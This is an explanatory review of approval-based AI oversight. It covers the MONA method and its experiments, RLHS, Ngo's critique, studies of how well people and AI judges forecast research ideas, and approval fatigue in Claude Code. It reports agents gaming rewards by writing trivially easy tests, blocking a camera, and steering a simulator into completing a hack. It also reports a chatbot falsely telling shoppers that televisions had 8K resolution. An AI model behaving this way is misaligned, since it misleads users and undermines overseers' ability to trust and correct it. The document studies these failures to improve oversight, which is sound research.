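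The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. But a detour adds only a few minutes, so the overseer could rate it 0.995 even when the bridge is sound. The detour's expected rating is then slightly above 0.995, and the agent takes it.

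### Immediate reward plus a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and tested it. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behavior the designer did not want. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps. For example, an agent might weaken a check in one step and exploit the weakness in a later one. An overseer who does not see the first step's purpose has no reason to mark it down.

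A task consists of steps numbered up to T. At step i the agent is in a situation sᵢ and takes an action aᵢ. It chooses the action by its policy, which is the rule that links situations to actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ r(s_T, a_T)].

Here r is the reward for a step, and E is the average over possible outcomes if the agent keeps following its policy. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. An action can therefore score well because of a reward many steps later, even if nobody understands how the action led to it.

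MONA maximizes only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward for the step. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula contains no later rewards, so the training is myopic, or short-sighted, and any foresight has to come from the overseer.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, neither of which earns anything immediately. Action A will earn a reward of 10 later, but the overseer does not understand how and forecasts only 1. Action B will earn 6, and the overseer forecasts 5. With γ set to 1, ordinary reinforcement learning favors A by 10 to 6, while MONA favors B by 5 to 1. Choosing B gives up something valuable if A's reward reflects a real achievement, but if the reward comes from a hack, it avoids the hack without anyone having to detect it.

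Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives an agent no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore does not prevent single-step hacks, such as telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues propose making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and combining MONA with other methods that help overseers judge.

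### Writing tests that are too easy

In the main experiment, the agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash (a small Google language model from 2024), had to solve short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output, and then wrote a program that was supposed to pass them. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement from training.

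A second copy of the model rated the tests on whether each input was allowed and each output was correct, but not on whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended mainly on the share of the agent's own tests that it passed.

One of the problems asks for a program that returns "True" if a triangle has at least two equal sides and "False" otherwise. An agent could write ten correct tests whose answers are all "True". A useless program that returns "True" for every triangle would then pass all ten.

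Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an agent to write easy tests because the reward for passing the tests also counts toward the earlier step of writing them. With MONA, the reward for writing the tests depends only on how the tests themselves are rated. Easy tests and thorough ones get the same rating if all of them are correct, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy.

The researchers trained ten agents with each method and then checked their programs against good tests that the agents had not written. The ordinary agents earned more reward during training than the MONA agents but did worse on these tests. The tests that the ordinary agents wrote had become simpler, and their programs often failed to solve the full problem.

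Both groups received the same kinds of reward, and both tried easy tests during training. The difference must therefore come from whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps. But the rater never asked for thorough tests, so the experiment does not show that an overseer's forecasts can teach an agent to plan well. The MONA agents presumably wrote reasonable tests because the model already tended to, and training did not discourage it.

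A second two-step experiment used invented loan applications. Ordinary reinforcement learning again produced reward hacking that the overseer's checks missed, but MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used an agent in a simulated 4×4 grid instead of a language model. The agent can push two boxes around the grid, which has a hole in one corner. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each other move. The designers want it to push in only one box, so the task ends as soon as a camera detects a box entering the hole. The agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

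Doing the task as intended takes six moves and earns a reward of about 0.95. A hack that involves blocking the camera takes 20 moves and earns about 1.8, so an agent that maximizes total reward should choose the hack.

The researchers based the approval for each possible move on how much an agent that behaved as intended could still expect to earn after it. This amounts to a perfect overseer, who knows the best honest route from every position. They then varied how many steps ahead the agents were trained to look. Agents that looked one step ahead, as in MONA, pushed a single box into the hole. The further ahead agents looked, the more likely they were to block the camera.

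The researchers also added random errors to the approval. Agents then needed to look several steps ahead to do the task reliably, but even with large errors, there was a range of steps at which they did well without hacking. A developer could not easily find that range in practice. The researchers found it by counting hacks, and MONA is meant for situations in which people can't recognize a hack.

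Random errors are also a mild test, because they push the agent in different directions in different situations. An overseer who consistently overrates one kind of bad move would push the agent toward it every time, just as reviewers who share a false belief will all misjudge the same proposal.

In a further test, the researchers used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in one box, which suggests that MONA doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering the hack.

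The gridworld agents were tiny, and the language model was a small one from 2024. The researchers also designed all three tasks to make hacking easy to find. The experiments are good evidence that MONA removes a particular incentive, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work on the leading systems of late 2026.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's formula does not specify how the overseer should determine rᴬ. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways, ordered roughly from safest to least safe, starting with pure forecasts and ending with the full use of outcomes.

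| How the overseer sets the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well the overseer could finish the task after this action | Rules out plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
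| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Allows any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the final reward | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be best for overseers to predict an action's usefulness without seeing what the agent does next. Evaluating a plan is usually easier than devising one and carrying it out, so overseers can approve some plans they could not devise or carry out themselves.

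A more accurate forecast isn't always a safer one. In a prediction market, traders bet on an outcome, and the price reflects how likely they think it is. If they notice that an agent has set up a hack, they will correctly bet that the agent will earn a high reward. An overseer who sees only the price will then approve the action without knowing why the reward will be high.

In one of the language-model tasks, reward hacking returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of a simulation. After the agent's first step, a separate model with fixed weights finished the task, and the reward it earned became the approval for that step. The training was still myopic, so the agent gained nothing by cooperating with its own later steps. But it could gain by influencing the separate model, and it quickly learned to make that model complete the hack.

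Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out. In research funding terms, they want evaluation to stay entirely ex ante.

### The cost of staying understandable

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but after the game they came to see it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because a human overseer could not have predicted how good it was.

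They accept this drawback of the method. An agent that learns only strategies whose value its overseer can see will not learn any that the overseer can't understand, whether harmful or excellent.

This is a preference for legible plans, which are not necessarily safe or familiar. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain each action before the overseer rates it, which would make more plans legible. But they warn that this could also make single-step reward hacking more likely, since the agent can learn to make a poor plan sound good.

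An agent trained with MONA can also do more than copy its overseer. Suppose the overseer can accurately rate each possible action by how well things would go if the overseer took over afterward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that always chooses the highest-rated action will, on average, earn at least as much reward as the overseer would have alone. For example, a chess player might recognize that a position is winning without being able to find the move that leads to it. An agent that searches through all the moves could find that move and get the player's approval.

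How much harm MONA does depends on how well the reward matches what people want. In Go the match is perfect, because the aim is to win and the reward is for winning. A strange strategy that wins is a good strategy, so MONA would only do harm. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a strange strategy that earns a high reward might be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

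As with dangerous research, giving up some good strategies makes sense only if a mistake could do enough harm.

Farquhar and colleagues used similar reasoning when they advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. Those systems worked in settings where little could go wrong, and developers could usually notice a hack and correct the reward, so the researchers recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust the monitor to catch them all. They expected MONA to become more useful as AI systems grew more capable, so their 2025 advice does not settle whether developers should use it now.

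### A learned overseer

A perfect overseer exists only in a simple simulation. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), the independent researcher Heath replaced the perfect one in the camera task with an imperfect one. Heath trained two simple statistical models on examples of the agent's moves. One estimated the chance that a move would lead to the intended behavior, and the other the chance that it would lead to a hack. The overseer's approval of a move was the first estimate minus the second.

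The table compares Heath's best result with results from the original experiment. In most of the remaining attempts, the agent did not get any box into the hole.

| Training | Intended behavior | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with learned approval | 11.9% | 0.0% |

With the learned overseer, the agent did not hack, but it seldom did the task either. Heath's training runs were too short to show that imperfect approval makes an agent safe but useless. The original agents trained for about a million steps, while Heath's trained for between 768 and 3,072. The best run had 1,536 steps, enough for only about 31 failed attempts at the task, which last 50 moves each.

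An agent that has barely learned to push boxes can't block the camera and then push two boxes into a hole, so the absence of hacking may reflect a lack of skill. With more training, the agent might have learned the intended behavior or learned to exploit mistakes in the approval. Most of the results also come from a single run of each version, so another run could give quite different results. Heath acknowledges these limits and describes the work as a pilot.

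Heath's learned overseer also had an advantage that a real one might lack, because it was trained on labeled examples of hacking. Such examples are easy to label when the hack is a box in front of a camera, but MONA is intended for hacks that people do not recognize.

This seems to be the only published follow-up that tests MONA itself, and nobody seems to have published a test on a stronger language model. It is therefore unknown how much ability a capable system would lose if it learned from a realistic overseer's forecasts.

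### Feedback after simulated consequences

Approval can also go wrong because the overseer's forecast is poor, and an agent can learn to make that forecast worse. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this happens when developers train chatbots on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation. A person who has just received advice has to guess how useful it will be, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Their remedy is to show the rater a simulation of what happens next before asking for the rating, which is close to the opposite of MONA.

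Liang and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot could see the price and features of three products, while the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The outcome of the shopper's decision was given a score, called true utility. It was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the shopper bought a product that did not meet the requirement. If the product did meet it, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost $800 would score 0.8.

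During training, a larger language model played the shopper and rated the chatbot. When it gave ratings immediately after the conversation, its satisfaction ratings rose as training went on, but true utility fell below zero. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution, but the chatbot claimed that two did. Another chatbot, trained on ratings the simulated shopper gave after learning whether the product met its needs, truthfully said that none did.

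Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots with 200 people, who each had a shopping task with a specific requirement. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
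| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate satisfaction ratings were about the same for both chatbots, even though one gave much worse advice. They saw the difference only after they learned whether the product met their needs.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated results don't need to be perfectly accurate, as long as the chatbot can't influence the errors. If the simulation doesn't take the chatbot's claims as facts, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. This is easy to arrange in the shopping task, because a television either has 8K resolution or does not. Simulating the results of a complicated plan is much harder, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for a process with many stages.

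The experiment is also a better argument against hasty approval than against approval in general. The shoppers had to rely on the chatbot for information about the products, but an overseer who could look up the products' features would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution without simulating anything. MONA allows the overseer to put far more effort into a forecast than a shopper would, and the overseer could even base approval on a whole research project. The experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024, and the people were not spending their own money.

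In reply, Farquhar and colleagues classify the chatbot's false claims as a single-step hack, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They worry that letting overseers see the consequences would make multi-step hacking possible again, and cite their own experiment with simulated outcomes. They think it would be safer, for future systems more capable than people, to rely on forecasts and find other ways to prevent single-step hacks.

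The two sets of results are compatible. In the shopping task, the simulation showed a fact that the chatbot couldn't change. In the MONA experiment, the agent's work was an input to the simulation, so the agent could influence its outcome. Seeing a result therefore helps an overseer most when the agent can't control the evidence. Neither team tried its method on the other's task, so nobody knows how MONA with a well-informed overseer would compare with feedback after simulated results.

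### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020, five years before MONA, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against training agents only on immediate approval. He thought it would make them much harder to train and would not clearly make them safer.

He first argued that judging actions by their predicted effects is a serious handicap. The developers of AlphaGo only had to reward it for winning. He estimated that the work would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the value of each move before training the program to make it. Likewise, it is easier to judge a speech after seeing how the audience reacts than from a draft, and easier to judge an idea for a company after someone has tried it.

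MONA's developers largely accept this point, since they use Move 37 to illustrate the same drawback. The disagreement is about how capable the overseer can be. If people can use AI assistants and plenty of time to judge each action, the overseer may remain more capable than the agent, which has to act quickly. Ngo agreed that such help made the approach less implausible, but he did not see why the overseer should use it to produce approval instead of ordinary rewards.

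His second argument is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s. For any M, a developer can define an ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards over time will behave exactly like one that takes the action with the highest approval at every step. This works because the most it can earn from s′ onward is max M(s′, a′). After discounting, that amount cancels the part that R subtracts, which leaves M(s, a). So if approval can lead to a certain kind of behavior, ordinary reinforcement learning can lead to the same behavior with a suitable reward.

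Ngo's equation is correct, but it does not make myopic training pointless. Calculating R requires the overseer's forecasts, so a developer who has only a flawed measure of success can't use the equation. The MONA experiments compared myopic and non-myopic training with the same flawed rewards, and agents exploited the flaws only when later rewards counted toward earlier actions. The equation does show that myopic training doesn't make an approval function safe. If the overseer's approval favors dangerous actions, a myopic agent will learn to take them.

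Ngo also pointed out that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted agent. An agent might learn to make long-term plans because they help it predict which actions the overseer will approve. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA offers no guarantee, since it removes only one incentive to hack. An agent might still have goals of its own, or the first step of a hack might happen to be the action that looks best to the overseer.

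Ngo also doubted that myopic training would prevent agents from tampering with the training process. He thought an agent was very unlikely to discover such tampering by accident, so one that did it would probably already have wanted to. The camera experiment is a partial counterexample, because ordinary agents with no prior goals learned to block the camera. But the experiment used a tiny grid where agents could easily come across the trick, and it would be much harder to stumble on a way to alter the code that runs the training.

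His last objection concerns manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer who rates each paragraph by how much it will help the book become a bestseller. The agent plans a novel that contains propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A prediction detailed enough to include the propaganda might persuade the overseer. If the prediction is too vague to persuade, it may also be too vague to identify a good first paragraph.

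An overseer may be able to see that a paragraph introduces a promising character without imagining every sentence that follows. Such a forecast could be good enough to guide the agent but not detailed enough to manipulate the overseer. Ngo thought this was unlikely for difficult tasks, because he suspected that engineering requires more precise predictions than persuasion does. For example, an overseer who wants an agent to build a rocket may have to know months in advance which bolts the rocket will need. None of the MONA experiments tested whether he was right, because they had at most two steps or used approval calculated from a simple grid.

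Ngo accepted that his objections are weaker for agents that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. He also accepted that some forecasting is unavoidable. If an agent's plans take decades to produce results, its developers can't wait for those results before training it, so someone has to judge at least part of each plan in advance.

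## How well people judge AI plans before they run

MONA depends on an overseer who can forecast how useful an action will be. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this kind of forecast on research plans. Researchers carried out ideas that experts had already scored, and experts then scored the results.

The ideas came from the team's earlier study of natural language processing, the field that builds software that handles human language. Experts wrote some of them, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the rest. The ideas were mostly new ways of prompting a language model, small enough to test within three months. Reviewers scored them without knowing which came from the AI.

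### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Forty-three researchers each completed a project. The team randomly assigned each of them an idea from one of the topics they had chosen, so nobody could pick the most promising idea. The AI had written 24 of these ideas and experts had written 19. The researchers could adjust details such as the test data but had to keep the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who again did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

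The table shows the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Measure | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the ideas were carried out, and lower afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

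It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. When each idea counted once, none of the final differences was significant. The human ideas scored significantly higher on everything in the table except novelty when Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general.

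Within each group, the scores were also poor at predicting which ideas would do well. The next table shows the correlation between ideas' scores before and after the work.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The team assigned ideas at random and not by score, so range restriction can't explain this result, though it partly explains the one for NIH grants. Lindner and Nakamura had wanted a test much like this for grants.

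With so few ideas, though, the correlations are imprecise. For the effectiveness of AI ideas, the 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers also lowers the correlations. If the average scores had a reliability of 0.5 both before and after the work, even perfect agreement between the underlying judgments would produce a correlation of only 0.5. Reviewers may therefore have some foresight, but these results give little reason to rely on it.

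### Why the scores fell

Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", and added that it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Afterward, reviewers could see whether the method had beaten simpler ones. They also noticed problems they had rarely mentioned before, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements.

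Some AI plans were impractical to carry out as written. One called for a dataset that did not exist. Six proposed hiring people to check the AI's output, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic checks. One of these six had seemed exciting partly because it promised evaluation by native speakers, and the lack of that evaluation later counted against the paper. But when Si and colleagues left out all six, scores for AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for human ideas, so these changes explain only a small part of the drop.

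The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because an experiment does not make an idea less new. Perhaps a full paper made it easier to see how much a method resembled existing ones.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 expert researchers pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which idea had performed better on standard tests. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be as high as about 63%, and the pairs were harder than average. Mathematically complex ideas that did not work often misled the experts.

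A language model that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs judged 64.4% of the same 45 pairs correctly. Leading models of the time without that training did no better than guessing. So the text of an idea contains some information about whether it will work, but neither the experts nor the models without that training used it well.

### The opposite of the usual complaint about grant panels

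Si and colleagues' reviewers thought the AI ideas were more novel than the human ones and gave them higher overall scores. These reviewers overrated attractive plans, whereas critics of grant panels worry that reviewers reject unfamiliar work. An overseer who overrated plans in the same way would approve too many impressive proposals that then failed.

Reviewers at the medical school described earlier, who also worked blind, seemed to penalize very novel proposals. But Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by unusual combinations of keywords, while Si's reviewers gave their own impression of it. An idea can sound new without combining topics in an unusual way. Si's reviewers also had no grant money to lose and judged only small ideas. They might have been more cautious about a five-year project.

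Because the correlations were weak, some ideas with low scores must also have turned out better than expected. The average scores show that overrating was the main problem with AI ideas, but reviewers may still have treated the boldest ones unfairly.

Experts have not always rated more recent AI proposals so highly. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts who did not know the source judged AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers. This comparison covered only AI proposals with no matching human paper and human papers with no matching AI proposal. The human papers also described finished research, which probably made them look more feasible.

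There is also some evidence that scientists are cautious when they judge AI hypotheses. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. They received usable ratings from 6,749 people, about one for every 18 papers whose authors they had invited. Scientists' interest in adopting a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how likely they thought it was to be true as on its novelty (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12). Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own.

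Bao and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to risk. But a hypothesis that is more likely to be true is usually worth more, so a scientist who cared only about expected value would also favor it. The preference for familiar hypotheses may be reasonable too, because the scientists had already studied the question and a hypothesis similar to theirs may have been more likely to be true. Nobody tested the AI's hypotheses, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the scientists were too cautious.

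### Newer models and automatic experiments

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind the best models of late 2026, and AI systems can now carry out many research ideas themselves. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 models proposed ideas and wrote the code to test them. One task was to improve a method for training a small language model to solve math problems. The existing method reached 48.0% accuracy.

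The models worked in rounds and could build on earlier results, but their new algorithms still did worse on average than the existing method, with accuracies of 44.5% to 46.5% depending on the model. Each model's best new algorithm reached between 60.0% and 67.4%. The highest score, 69.4%, came from carefully adjusting settings and was slightly better than the best student entry in a Stanford graduate class. On a second task, the models cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

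Nobody scored these ideas before the experiments, so the study can't show whether people still overrate AI plans. But it suggests that an overseer may not need to predict which idea is best if all the experiments are cheap and safe enough to run.

The team also used the results as a reward to train a smaller model to propose ideas. The model's average idea improved, but its best idea did not. On the training-time task, 51 of the first 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, and by the end 119 of 128 were. Ideas that failed to run received no reward, and ideas the model had thought about longer, which were probably more complex, failed more often. So rewarding results can also produce unambitious plans, because a model can learn to avoid failure even if no overseer has ever turned down a bold proposal.

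*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts at choosing experiments. A separate AI agent did the programming for everyone. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the computing time (2.3 times as efficient, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models could see the results of each experiment before choosing the next, so they may have succeeded partly by learning quickly from failures.

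Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None of these, and none of the human submissions, contained a component new to the research literature. The tasks had clear scores and limited computing time, which may have favored adjusting known methods.

Newer models can also predict some results quite well. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each of several hundred changes would improve an AI system. Across five kinds of research, its ranking of the changes correlated with the real ranking at 0.51 on average. When it could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77.

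These correlations are much higher than those in Si and colleagues' study, but the outcomes were easier to predict. The changes were specific and a test score measured each result, whereas Si's reviewers had to predict what other reviewers would think of a whole paper. The improvement from 0.51 to 0.77 still suggests that an overseer can judge plans better with a record of what happened to similar ones.

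### When another AI does the judging

An AI overseer can be too generous or too strict depending on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested 12 models on research proposals labeled weak or strong based on conference reviewers' scores. With ordinary instructions, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the strong ones on average. When told to be much tougher, they approved 19.9% of the weak proposals and 36.2% of the strong ones.

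Suppose an overseer receives 100 weak proposals and 100 strong ones. With ordinary instructions, it approves about 166, of which 55% are strong. With the tougher instructions, it approves about 56, of which 65% are strong, but it refuses 64 strong proposals instead of 8.

AI judges may also prefer obvious plans. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments, and other AI agents then tried to run all of them. Before the results were known, the same models ranked the proposals in a fresh session. They tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, and their first choices included fewer non-obvious experiments that went beyond the original paper than random picks would have. Yet a panel of AI auditors later judged experiments of that kind sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest.

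This is closer to conservatism, as defined at the start, than anything in the studies of people reviewing AI ideas. But AI models made all the judgments of value, with no human judgments for comparison. The less obvious experiments were also less likely to meet the proposing models' own thresholds for success, though about two-thirds of these experiments came from two models that usually set stricter tests.

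By contrast, *HindSight* (2026) found that AI judges gave high scores to ambitious, broadly stated ideas that seldom matched later published research. Matching against later publications may undervalue ideas so original that nobody else pursued them. Still, the result fits the view that an evaluator can be impressed by how novel a plan sounds.

Detail can be just as misleading. When experts compared AI proposals in *Ideation Arena* (2026), their judgments of overall quality closely followed how specific the proposals were. This preference is partly sensible, because a specific plan is easier to check. But in *Tampered ML* (2026), AI judges sometimes preferred a flawed experiment because its details looked precise and followed standard practice, even when those details were the flaw. A detailed plan can therefore seem clear to an overseer who has not checked it.

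### Approving commands one at a time

Research ideas take weeks to test, but people who program with AI agents may have to make a decision every few minutes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. After many requests, people may stop reading them carefully, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. At the time, users accepted 93% of the requests. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

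A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. To find out how carefully people read the commands, someone has to include one that they should refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They worked on programming tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

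Testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, an AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

That decline is what approval fatigue would produce, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click "approve" from the start. They also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk.

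The test also did not measure how many harmless commands the classifier would have stopped, and a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most of its paying users. It had earlier accepted that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

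Even with these reservations, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous. Asking a person to approve every step does little to protect against harm if the person has stopped reading the steps.

### What a rejected plan means

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People therefore seem to pay more attention to plans, though the rejection rate may also be higher because they ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult or they are unsure what they want.

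Anthropic's figure does not separate the different reasons for a rejection. The plan may be bad, or the agent may have misunderstood the request. The user may have changed her mind after seeing what the work would involve, or may like most of the plan but want one step done differently.

It also doesn't show how ambitious the rejected plans were. Suppose there were equal numbers of plans for large rewrites and small repairs, and users rejected 50% of the large ones and 28% of the small ones. The overall rate would be 39%. That difference could mean that users disliked ambition, but it could also mean that large plans misunderstood the request more often and users rejected exactly the plans that did.

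We can learn even less about ambition from the figures for commands. People who approve 97% of requests are mostly letting routine work continue, and a command can be dangerous without being ambitious, such as one that deletes someone's files. The test with paid testers measured how often people missed a threat, but not whether they turned down good work.

To test whether users are biased against ambitious plans, a developer would need to compare how often they reject modest and ambitious plans of equal expected value. This would be easier than in grant review, where rejected work often never gets done. For many programming tasks, the developer could run the rejected plans on a copy of the project and see what they would have achieved.

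## Which causes of conservatism carry over to AI approval

Until someone runs that comparison, we can ask why grant panels turn down bold work and whether the same reasons apply to AI approval. We have seen five causes so far: reviewers don't fully understand unusual work, they give weaknesses more weight than strengths, funders average the reviewers' scores, officials fear blame for visible failures, and applicants learn to submit what gets funded.

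### Limited understanding

With MONA, this cause carries over by design, because the agent learns only strategies whose value its overseer can see. The gap in understanding between overseer and agent may also become wider than the one in grant review, where reviewers and applicants have similar training. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI research may come to depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

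But an overseer with limited understanding isn't necessarily cautious. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one proposal. Five AI models judged which proposal in each pair was more novel and which a small team could more easily finish. The researchers tended to prefer the more novel proposal (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, depending on the model) and the one that looked harder to finish (correlations with ease of −0.29 to −0.42). Critics of grant panels would expect the opposite. However, AI models rated the novelty and difficulty, and the researchers had no money at stake.

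AI judges have a different weakness. They give nearly everything a middling score. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models rarely called an idea "not novel" and mostly chose categories 3 and 4. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) also reports a bias toward medium novelty. When Bao and colleagues told AI judges to use extreme scores, the standard deviation of the ratings grew by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale. An AI overseer with this bias wouldn't single out bold plans for rejection, but it wouldn't recognize exceptional ones either. Trivial factors could then decide the ranking. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that minor changes to a judge's instructions swung its accuracy, especially on AI-generated ideas.

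A model can also fail to favor novel proposals when people do favor them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals. People were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was not.

### Weaknesses, averages and blame

Gallo and Schmaling's reviewers gave less weight to a proposal's importance after seeing a weakness in it. Whether an AI overseer does the same depends partly on its instructions, since the tougher instructions in *SoundnessBench* made models reject most of the strong proposals. AI reviewers can also notice a problem and approve the work anyway. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents wrote papers about made-up experiments. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers, and some reviewers raised concerns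 about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score.

Averaging scores matters less when one person decides, for example when a programmer approves a plan for her own software. It matters again if a developer trains an agent on ratings pooled from many people, because a plan they disagree about gets a middling reward.

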